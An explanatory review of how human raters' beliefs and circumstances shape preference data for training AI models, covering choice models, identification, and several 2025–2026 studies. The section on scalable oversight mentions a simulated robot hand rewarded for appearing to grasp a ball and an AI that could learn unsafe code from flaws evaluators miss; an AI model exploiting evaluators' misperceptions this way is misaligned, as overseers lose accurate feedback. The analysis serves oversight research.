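Most of these models start from the *logistic choice rule*. If outputs A and B are worth U(A) and U(B) to a rater, the chance that the rater chooses A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[U(A) − U(B)])).

The number α measures how reliably the rater picks the better output. With α = 1, a rater chooses A 50% of the time if the two are equally good, 73% if A is one point better and 95% if it is three points better. The Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's rankings has the same form.

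The rule doesn't settle what U is. Dandekar and colleagues compare three possibilities for raters who watch short clips of an agent, such as a self-driving car, and say which clip they prefer:

- *Reward received*: U is the total reward the agent collects during the clip.
- *Regret*: U measures how far each action falls short of the best available one, assuming that the agent acts perfectly from then on.
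- *Belief*: U measures how good each action is if the agent goes on to act as the rater expects.

The regret and belief models both add up the *advantages* of the actions in the clip. An action's advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected future reward in situation s if the agent behaves as usual, and Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if it first takes action a and then behaves as usual. The regret model calculates advantages for a perfect agent and the belief model for the agent the rater imagines, so the two models agree if the rater imagines a perfect agent.

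A simplified version of an example from the paper separates the three. An agent can make a safe move, which ends the game with 0 points, or a risky one, after which it must choose between a move that wins 1 point and a move that loses 1 point. Raters see only the first move. With α = 1 and no discounting of later rewards, the models predict:

| Model | Risky move minus safe move | Chance of preferring the risky move |
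|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | +1 | 73% |
| Belief that the agent wins 30% of the time | −0.4 | 40% |

Neither first move brings a reward, so the reward model predicts that the rater is equally likely to prefer either one. The regret model predicts a preference for the risky move, because a perfect agent would go on to win. But a rater who expects the agent to blunder prefers the safe move.

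In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) introduced the regret model and found that it described people's preferences better than the reward model did. The reward model was still dominant in 2023, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The belief model hasn't been fitted to people's choices and compared with the regret model. Dandekar and colleagues' driving-video experiment tested only whether choices shift after a video.

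Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a similar model based on *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward in the clip plus the reward the rater expects afterwards. In the example, it gives the same 40% as the belief model.

### The cost of a mistaken belief

Dandekar and colleagues also ask how much harm a rater's mistaken belief can do to the agent that learns from it. Their answer is a bound:

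J(mistaken) ≥ J(ideal) − δ/(1 − γ)

- J(mistaken) is the total reward to expect from an agent trained on the preferences of a rater with a mistaken belief.
- J(ideal) is the same quantity if the rater holds an ideal belief, meaning one whose preferences produce the best agent that training could achieve on those clips. That agent need not be perfect.
- δ is the rater's error about the value of one action in one situation.
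- γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away has the weight γᵗ.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the bound describes an agent that repeats the mistake at every step and loses δ each time. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20 points. In an appendix, Dandekar and colleagues multiply δ by the share of discounted time the agent spends in the situation where it makes the mistake. If that share is 5%, the bound falls to 1 point. A rater's mistakes about rare situations therefore matter little unless they are very large.

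However, the bound can fail under the paper's definition of δ. Several beliefs may count as ideal, and δ is the distance to the nearest one. In the risky-move example with γ = 0.9, suppose the agent would in fact always lose. A rater who puts the chance of losing at 49% prefers the risky move. A belief of just over 50% would have led to the right preference, so δ is only about 0.02 and the bound allows a loss of about 0.2. But the trained agent ends up 0.9 points worse off. Dandekar and colleagues also describe the ideal belief as accurate, and the bound does hold if δ is the distance from the action's true value.

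The proof also assumes that raters never choose the worse option by accident and that the agent learns about each situation separately. In a neural network, a preference about one situation can change behaviour in others, and the paper has no bound for that case.

### Simulated raters on a grid

To see what happens when an agent has limits, Dandekar and colleagues simulated one on a grid of 7 by 7 squares. It starts in one corner and earns 200 points if it reaches another. Two squares on the edge between them are cliffs, which cost 200 points and end the run. The agent makes a random move some of the time, and the simulated raters have their own belief about how often. Each rater judged clips from the same kind of random wandering by the belief model, and the agent learned from those judgments. The table gives its average return after training:

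| Random moves the rater expects | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The accurate belief gives the best result in three of the four columns. When the agent moves at random 30% or 50% of the time, raters who expect perfect control teach it to walk beside the cliffs, and the agent often falls off.

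The exception is the agent that makes 10% random moves. It earns 1.47 when trained on preferences from raters who know this, but 3.11 when the raters wrongly expect no random moves. Dandekar and colleagues explain that walking near the cliffs is worthwhile when there is very little noise. But if that route were best for this agent, a rater who knew the noise level should have preferred it too. Learning from a limited set of noisy preferences must also affect the result. Raters who expect perfect control may, for example, see larger differences between good and bad moves and so give more consistent answers.

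The exception is large enough to change the overall comparison. If the four kinds of agent were equally common, raters who always assumed perfect control would produce an average return of −0.37, slightly better than the −0.42 from raters who were always right. Larger mistakes also weren't always worse. For the agent that made 50% random moves, raters who expected 10% did more damage than raters who expected none. The experiment supports the claim that assuming a perfect agent can be harmful, but it doesn't establish that developers should always give raters an accurate picture of the agent.

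### Fear or pessimism?

The experimenters chose the simulated raters' values and beliefs, but with real raters they see only choices.

Suppose a rater chooses between a fast and a slow route for a self-driving car. The fast route gains 2 points but risks a crash that would lose C points, and the rater believes that the crash has probability p. To the rater, the fast route is worth 2 − pC more than the slow one. A fearful rater thinks a crash is unlikely but terrible, with p = 0.1 and C = 30. A pessimistic rater thinks it is more likely but less serious, with p = 0.3 and C = 10. The difference is 2 − 3 = −1 for both raters, so with α = 1 each chooses the fast route 27% of the time.

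Any other pair with pC = 3 would give the same answer, so more choices of this kind would never distinguish them. But if the true risk is 10%, the car should take the slow route for the fearful rater and the fast route for the pessimistic one, who would gain 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1 point from it. A developer who assumes that every rater knows the true risk will mistake the pessimist for a fearful rater and train a car that is too cautious.

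The simplest remedy is to ask raters for p. If a rater says 10%, C must be 30. But this works only if raters report the risk they act on. If a rater acts on a risk of 10% but reports 20%, the developer will wrongly conclude that C is 15.

A researcher can also shift p and see how the choices change, but not every shift helps:

| What the rater now believes | Fearful rater chooses fast | Pessimistic rater chooses fast |
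|---|---|---|
| Original belief | 27% | 27% |
| The risk is 5% | 62% | 82% |
| The risk is 5 percentage points lower than before | 62% | 38% |
| The risk is half what it was before | 62% | 62% |

A researcher can tell the two raters apart by moving both to the same known risk or by lowering the risk by a known number of points. Halving the risk doesn't work, because pC falls from 3 to 1.5 for both raters. If a safety report made raters feel "twice as safe", the researcher would therefore learn nothing about C unless they also measured p.

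In practice α is unknown too. A rater with p = 0.1, C = 25 and α = 2 also chooses the fast route 27% of the time. We can find both α and C by observing the same rater at two known levels of risk. The log odds of choosing the fast route are 2α − αCp, a straight line in p, so the intercept gives α and the slope then gives C.

All this assumes that the shift changes only p. A crash video could make a crash seem both more likely and more dreadful. Suppose it raises p from 0.05 to 0.1 and C from 20 to 30, so that the share choosing the fast route falls from 73% to 27%. With the new dread but the old belief, the model predicts 62%. No experiment observes this mixed quantity, Y(1, M(0)), directly. We can calculate it from the model only because the model assumes that all raters have the same p and C. The change in belief then accounts for 35 of the 46 percentage points. If we change the belief first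 and the dread second, it accounts for only 23. Because p multiplies C, the two interact, and the split depends on the order even when the model is exactly right.

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, who infer goals from people's own actions, have the same difficulty separating goals from beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that inferring goals from choices between clips may require weaker assumptions.

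### When a rater misses something

Raters can be wrong about what they have just seen, as well as about an agent's future. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, some evaluators watching a video rewarded the hand because they thought it was grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting such feedback to the behaviour the rater believed they saw. The reward would then count as evidence that grasping the ball is good, not that hovering in front of it is.

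Lang's earlier work with Foote and others described a belief as a set of probabilities over everything the AI might have done. Lang and Forré think that people are more likely to judge an output by a few general features, so they describe a belief as a list of numbers, the strength of each feature the rater thinks is present. They assume that

- the true value of an output is the sum, over all features, of the feature's true strength times its value to the rater, and
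- the rater's score is the same sum with believed strengths in place of true ones.

In their first example, a child called Alice scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If n is the value of non-linear telling and m is the value of moral lessons, story 2 gives n + m = 1 and story 4 gives 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1. The value of rule-breaking is then −2 (from story 1), and the value of scariness is 1 (from story 3). Four scores are enough to predict Alice's opinion of any story with known features. Three would be enough if we already knew that Alice's values for scariness and moral lessons were equal and opposite.

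In general, the scores determine the true values if every possible output's true list of feature strengths is a weighted sum of the lists the rater believed. Raters can be wrong about individual outputs, but they have to notice each important feature in at least one output.

In a second example, an evaluator scores four blocks of computer code and sees no security flaw in any of them, although one contains a flaw. The scores are then compatible with any value the evaluator might place on security flaws, including a positive one, so an AI system trained on them might learn to write unsafe code. If the evaluator also scores a fifth block and notices a flaw in it, the scores determine that value, even though the evaluator still misses the first flaw.

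For example, suppose valid code adds 1 point to a score and a flaw subtracts 5. The evaluator gives 1 to a valid block whose flaw they miss and −4 to a valid block whose flaw they notice. A model that includes only the true features has the same inputs for both blocks, so it predicts their average score, −1.5, and estimates the penalty for a flaw at 2.5 points. A model that also includes what the evaluator noticed recovers the full 5-point penalty and can correct the first block's score from 1 to −4.

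Using these models requires knowing what the evaluator believed, but Lang and Forré show that an exact copy of those beliefs isn't necessary. A substitute is enough if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model allows and adds no ambiguity. They suggest building one from two versions of a large AI model. One would process the whole output and represent its features internally, and the other would represent what the human evaluator believes. The second version could be made by showing the model only what the human saw, prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, or using a less capable copy from earlier in its training.

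They haven't tested any of this, and they call the imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part. A model that answers like a human evaluator may still internally represent the flaw the evaluator missed, and the correction would then fail. The theory also assumes that values add up linearly and that evaluators can give exact scores. If evaluators only choose between outputs, their values can be identified only up to a constant. That is harmless when the feature strengths have the same total for every output, but for the internal features of large models this total generally varies.

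### Emails "edited by ChatGPT"

It is possible to test a model of belief more directly by asking people what they believe before and after they see some evidence. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a person should assign to a claim H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025), in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, recruited 308 professionals and analysed the answers of 232. They excluded people who didn't finish or who failed attention checks, and eight who began with a belief of 0 or 100%, which Bayes' rule cannot change. Each participant read four email exchanges in which one employee of a marketing agency asked another for advice. The adviser was reliable or unreliable, and the argument strong or weak. People had written all the emails, but for half the participants the adviser's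 sign-off included "(Edited by ChatGPT)".

Participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the first employee was to follow the advice, before and after reading the exchange. A reliable adviser raised the change in this estimate by 20.9 points, and a strong argument raised it by 18.7. The ChatGPT label lowered the change by 7.2 points. The label did not interact significantly with the adviser's reliability or the strength of the argument.

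Karabelnicoff and Madsen compared the estimates with the predictions of a Bayesian model whose settings came from a pilot study of 70 people. The predictions accounted for 86.5% of the variation in final beliefs without the label and 85.6% with it. They conclude that people reason about the source and the argument in much the same way when ChatGPT is involved.

The model's close fit doesn't explain the label's effect, however. Its settings describe how reliable the advisers seemed in the pilot and how strong the arguments seemed, and it has no separate settings for ChatGPT. The measure of fit also comes from a regression, which can adjust for a constant gap. If the label lowered every estimate by 7 points, the model would fit both groups equally well without explaining the drop.

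The pattern does count against the explanation that the label makes an email less informative. By Bayes' rule, less informative evidence should move people less in either direction. Take someone who starts at 50%. A good email that is 70% likely if the claim is true and 30% likely if it is false raises the belief to 70%, and a bad one with the figures reversed lowers it to 30%. If the label changed these likelihoods to 60% and 40%, the beliefs would be 60% and 40%. The label would then lower belief after a good email and raise it after a bad one, whereas the study found a similar drop for all the emails. The study may have been too small to detect a modest interaction between the label and email quality.

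Participants predicted what a fictional employee would do, so the 7 points may reflect how they think colleagues react to ChatGPT rather than their own beliefs about it. They might have found the advice just as convincing themselves.

### Handing a task to an AI

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, recorded beliefs and choices much more often. In their experiment, 240 people each completed ten rounds of checking grammar, ten of planning travel and ten of answering questions about pictures, for a total of 7,200 rounds. In each round, they could answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Participants didn't know that the AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

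The Bayesian model treats a person's starting belief as if it came from n earlier answers. After the k-th answer, the belief should change by

(result − current belief) / (n + k),

where the result is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Someone who starts at 60% with n = 9 should move up to 64% after a correct first answer or down to 54% after a wrong one. To find n, Biswas and colleagues asked people at the start of each task what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one.

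People's beliefs moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far as the model predicted. Because n came from their own forecasts, they moved about half as far as they had said they would. Careless answers to the hypothetical questions may explain some of this shortfall, because they would pull the estimated rate towards zero.

Beliefs also predicted choices. The log-odds of handing a round to the AI rose by 1.82 as belief in its accuracy went from 0 to 100%, so each 10-point increase in belief went with about 20% higher odds. When the regression included people's confidence in their own answers, the weights were 1.92 on belief and −1.54 on self-confidence. This roughly fits the logistic choice rule, which predicts equal and opposite weights if people compare the AI's chance of being right with their own. But the weights are small. For someone otherwise undecided, thinking the AI 20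 points more accurate than themselves would raise their chance of using it only from 50% to about 58%.

People reported each belief before the choice it predicts, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. Confounding is still possible because nobody randomized the beliefs. General trust in automation is an obvious possible confounder, since it predicted both higher starting beliefs and more delegation. Controlling for it, along with knowledge of AI and enjoyment of thinking, reduced the estimate only from 1.82 to 1.76, so trust seems to explain very little of the estimate, though an unmeasured confounder could still matter.

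The choice of comparison mattered much more for another finding. Biswas and colleagues report that people carry beliefs over from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief 3 points higher in the next. When they compared each person only with themselves, the difference shrank to 0.4 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Much of the apparent carry-over may come from some people being optimistic about AI in every task. This within-person comparison probably understates the carry-over, because an unusually high starting belief in the second task tends to raise the belief at the end of that task while making the next starting belief look like a fall.

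The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test of whether beliefs carry over from one task to the next. Some carry-over seems real, but it is modest. People's starting beliefs rose by 0.9 points for every 10 points of accuracy the AI had shown in the previous task. Moving from an AI that was right 30% of the time to one that was right 90% of the time would raise the next starting belief by about 5 points.

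The same approach could help to establish whether beliefs cause delegation. Within each task, the rounds in which the AI made mistakes were chosen at random. A researcher could therefore compare people who saw an early mistake with people who saw an early success, using the early outcome as an instrument for their beliefs about the AI's accuracy. The exclusion restriction would still need a defence, because a mistake might also annoy people or make the task look harder.

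## Inferring reasons from large sets of preference data

Delegation experiments can record a belief before every choice, but most preference data contain only a prompt, two outputs and a vote. To find out why raters preferred one output, researchers usually look for features that correlate with winning.

### What a feature coefficient measures

The usual method adds features to the Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's rankings:

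log odds that A wins = (score of A's model − score of B's model) + γ × (feature of A − feature of B)

If there are several features, each has its own γ. Arena uses this equation to control for style. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which copies the method, the features are an answer's length and how many headers, list items and bold passages it has. The style-controlled ranking has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Its scores predict how often one AI model would beat another if their answers did not differ in these features.

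Nobody assigned the features at random, so γ may not be their effect on votes. Suppose that raters always choose the more complete of two answers and don't care about length, and that the more complete answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 70% of the votes, which gives length a coefficient of 0.85. Yet padding an answer would win no votes, and adjusting a leaderboard for length would take away credit for completeness. The coefficient could also be 0.85 if length itself impressed raters, in which case padding would win votes and the adjustment would be right.

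*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studies about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed arena. It notes that earlier work on Arena's style control couldn't settle whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality, so it compares style-adjusted rankings with outside measures of capability. If the adjustment brought the two closer, that would suggest style distracts voters from capability, though voters may also value a clear layout for its own sake.

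A more direct check is to change one feature and keep the others fixed. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) did this with language models in place of human raters. A regression on the models' ordinary choices predicted the results of the controlled comparisons, with correlations of 0.94 for choices between numbers and 0.88 for names. So an observational regression can come close to the causal answer. But the features that might matter are much easier to list for a number than for a page of scientific prose.

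### More varied citations, but fewer of them

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers on SciArena, a platform for comparing AI answers to scientific questions. Both answers in a pair drew on the same retrieved documents, and raters could open the cited sources. The analysis left out ties and answers without citations.

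Hou and colleagues counted the citations in each answer and measured their diversity, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites eight papers once each has a diversity of 3 bits. If five of its eight citations go to one paper and the other three go to different papers, the diversity is about 1.5 bits. They also measured the average age of the sources, the answer's length, and how much of its content the other answer lacked.

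They then fitted a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that estimates an average effect for each feature and lets some effects vary between groups, here subjects, types of question and pairs of AI models. Each AI model also has its own baseline. Without these baselines, citations would look valuable just because an AI model that wrote better answers also happened to cite more.

The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer on one feature grows by one standard deviation. The second column comes from ResearchQA, a smaller set of 169 comparisons.

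| Feature | SciArena (95% interval) | ResearchQA (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.78 (0.06 to 3.51) | +11.65 (5.31 to 17.99) |
| Number of citations | −3.55 (−5.34 to −1.75) | −6.47 (−12.88 to −0.05) |
| Content the other answer lacks | +4.21 (1.00 to 7.43) | −0.22 (−8.66 to 8.22) |
| Length | −1.21 (−3.40 to 0.99) | +21.41 (13.86 to 28.96) |

The SciArena effects are small. A one standard deviation increase in diversity would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 51.8%, and the interval only just excludes zero. The interval may also be too narrow, because the model has no term for the individual rater. If a few researchers who voted often like varied citations, the model treats their votes as if they came from many people.

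Hou and colleagues' conclusion that people prefer fewer citations overall is broader than what the coefficient measures, because the coefficient compares answers with different numbers of citations but the *same* diversity. An answer that cites eight papers once each and an answer that cites the same eight papers twice each both have a diversity of 3 bits. The loss of 3.5 points may therefore be largely a penalty for citing the same sources repeatedly. Adding a new source usually raises both the number of citations and the diversity, and their coefficients have opposite signs.

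The ResearchQA results have the same signs for citations, but they are weaker support than they seem. All its comparisons are between the same two AI models, and the regression has no baseline for either model. If one model wrote better answers that were also longer and cited more varied sources, the regression would attribute the effect of their quality to length and diversity.

Even if the citation penalty is real, several explanations fit it equally well:

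| Why raters might mark down extra citations | What should reduce the penalty |
|---|---|
| They believe the AI is padding the answer to look scholarly | Telling them that a separate program adds a citation wherever a sentence uses a source |
| They believe they would have to check every source | Showing the supporting passage beside each citation |
| The citations interrupt the sentences | Moving the citations to footnotes |
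| Answers with repeated citations are worse in some unmeasured way | None of these changes |

Only two of these explanations involve a belief, and we can't tell from the votes which of the four apply. Hou and colleagues describe their results as correlations and don't claim that citations cause anyone's preference.

In a controlled test on four language models acting as judges, the researchers altered the reference list of one answer and left its text unchanged. Wrong years or scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose that answer. The same test on people would show whether references affect human votes, but not which belief was responsible for any effect.

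### Users' aims as a hidden cause

The examples so far leave out a feature of the output. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) focuses more on cases that leave out a feature of the rater. On many platforms, the same person writes the prompt and votes on the answers. For example, medical experts may ask more technical questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do.

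Suppose that experts choose the answer with more jargon 80% of the time and laypeople choose it 30% of the time. If people rate answers to their own prompts and experts write 90% of the technical ones, jargon wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of the votes on technical prompts. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to favor jargon on technical prompts, even though laypeople choose the answer with less jargon 70% of the time. If raters were instead assigned to prompts at random from a population with 20% experts, jargon would win 40% of the votes.

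A belief could be the hidden cause in the same way. Users who think an AI system is unreliable may ask it only questions they can easily check, and may also prefer answers that show their working.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the assumptions a developer needs to predict votes on new combinations of prompts and answers. As in mediation analysis, there must be no unmeasured confounders, which here would affect both the texts raters see and the votes they give. The data must also have coverage, which they call *overlap*, meaning that every kind of rater has some chance of seeing every combination of the features that matter. If some combinations never occur, collecting more data in the same way won't supply the missing votes.

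Their case study uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset with two parts. In one, people asked for help and judged the answers by how helpful they were. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful answers and judged them by how harmless they were. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic votes that judge each part by the other aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore build training sets of 30,000 comparisons and control how often the aim matched the type of prompt. They trained three kinds of reward model, each of which knew the rater's aim:

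- *Base*: the aim is one more input, alongside the text.
- *Multihead*: the model forms one internal summary of the text, and a separate scorer for each aim reads it.
- *Adversarial*: the same, but a further network tries to guess the aim from the summary. Training changes the summary to make that guess harder, which removes clues about the type of prompt.

The important test uses mismatched cases, such as when a rater who wants helpfulness judges answers to a harmful request. Random guessing would be right half the time.

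| Training data in which aim matches prompt | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When the training data contains no mismatched cases, all three models do little better than guessing on them. Trained this way, the adversarial model is right on 68.4% of matched cases, the best of the three, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary data would not notice the failure. Making 10% of the training data mismatched raises the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched cases by 5.4 points, but the base model's by only 1 point.

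The adversarial method could also do harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the type of prompt can change what people want from an answer; they may want a summary to be more concise than a story, for example. Removing clues about the prompt could remove that information too, though it didn't seem to hurt here. The case study also assumes that the developer knows each rater's aim, which is rarely true in practice.

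Poor overlap can make reward models less accurate even without confounding. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar scored answers by a fixed formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, and trained reward models on the resulting choices. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, the models were right on 64.5% of test pairs in which the qualities conflicted. At a correlation of 0.9, this fell to 57.8%. Only pairs in which each answer is better on one of the two qualities show how raters weigh them. If the differences between answers on these qualities are normally distributed, the share of such pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at a correlation of 0 but 14% at 0.9. In the full dataset the correlation was 0.63, so about 28% of pairs would be informative.

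Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend controlled data collection over more sophisticated models. A developer could assign prompts to raters at random and generate pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. They also suggest asking raters for their reasons. That may help reveal a rater's aim, but Wu's raters often gave reasons for choices they hadn't made.

Random assignment also has the drawback that people must judge answers to questions they would never have asked, and they may have no opinion about those answers.

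### Preferences that the question creates

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded preferences don't exist until someone asks for them. They draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues call a response with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*, and a judgment that a rater puts together on the spot a *constructed preference*. They propose four checks of whether a rater is consistent:

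- *Time*: does the rater give the same item the same score later?
- *Wording*: do two versions of the same request get similar scores?
- *Order*: does the choice between two outputs survive swapping their positions?
- *Related items*: does the rater take a coherent position on items that involve the same value?

Ghafouri and colleagues checked consistency over time in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which a rater had scored exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% isn't an estimate of how common non-attitudes are. They also report conflicting rates of inconsistency among similar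 pairs in PRISM, 20% in one table and 55% in another, with the same cut-offs.

For the check on wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. In three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The researchers also surveyed 15 people about two pairs of prompts and found a significant effect of wording for one pair. They report no results for order. For related items, they measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme such as self-harm, compared with random sets of the same rater's scores.

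Raters can be inconsistent and still have a preference. Under the logistic choice rule, a rater who slightly prefers A might choose it 75% of the time. If asked twice, this rater would give two different answers 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a rater has a weak but real preference. To identify non-attitudes, a developer would need to know how often raters contradict themselves on pairs that are about equally close.

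The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average, and filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results, but leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. However, strictness may itself make a rater count as consistent, because someone who scores almost every prompt about self-harm near 100 has little room to vary within that theme.

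Their argument also applies to questions about beliefs. A rater who has never wondered whether anyone checked an answer may form a view when asked in a questionnaire, and the analyst might then mistake that view for the reason behind a vote.

### Working conditions as a hidden cause

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that prolonged stress, for example from reading about abuse and suicide, leads raters to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

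In the paper's example of how this could affect training, 20% of votes come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive reply. This raises the reply's share of votes by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Adding more raters in the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift. A reward model that fits the votes exactly would score the supportive reply 0.12 higher relative to the other. In an idealized version of RLHF, this multiplies the trained model's odds of giving that reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

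These numbers are illustrations. Most of the documented evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changes votes in RLHF. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that raters' preference for supportive replies grows with their exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires companies' internal records, which an analyst could also use to check whether votes drift within a shift or whether many raters' votes change together after a new policy.

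Outsiders can examine only the finished models. The paper describes plans for an audit with 200 prompts, on subjects ranging from grief to neutral facts, and a pilot on three training stages of the open model Tulu 3. It reports no results from either. Even a clear pattern wouldn't reveal much about human raters, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for Tulu 3's newly generated comparisons.

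A developer could test the idea with fewer resources by repeating some comparisons and randomly placing each repeat early or late in a shift. The repeats would also serve as Ghafouri and colleagues' check on time.

### Adding beliefs to the pipeline

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeated items would add 5–10% to the cost of collecting ratings. In their example, 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each cost $5,000, and 500 repeats add $250. Including checks on wording raises the estimate to 15–25%, and a full set of checks raises it to 50% or more. They don't estimate the cost of adding a question about beliefs, but it can be roughly calculated from the same example.

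Suppose the developer asks about beliefs in 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons, and the question takes a fifth as long as the comparison itself. At the same rate of pay, this adds $100, or 2%. The developer should ask before the vote, to limit reverse causation, and about each output separately, because a belief that adds equally to the appeal of both outputs doesn't affect which one the rater chooses. If the developer selects the 1,000 comparisons at random, it can compare them with the other 9,000 to test whether asking changes the votes. It should also record who voted and when. These data would show whether a belief is correlated with votes, but confounding could still explain the correlation.

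Randomizing the belief costs more. The developer could attach a notice such as "An expert has checked this answer's sources" to one of the two outputs at random. About 2,200 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the notice raises an output's share of wins from 50% to 53%. At $0.50 per comparison, that would cost $1,100.

However, the notice has to be true of whichever answer it is randomly assigned to, so an expert has to check both answers, and the developer can use only pairs in which both pass. At $5 per check, this would cost at least $22,000. As in other experiments with randomized information, the notice might also change beliefs other than the one the developer meant to change.

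Explaining an association like the citation penalty would take far more votes, because the developer would have to show that changing a belief makes the number of citations matter less. Judging by the width of Hou and colleagues' interval, detecting that a notice halves the penalty would take roughly 100,000 comparisons. These would cost $50,000 at $0.50 each, and researchers who can judge scientific answers would charge much more. Voters on public leaderboards are unpaid, so the main drawback of a belief question there would be that some users would leave instead of answering it.
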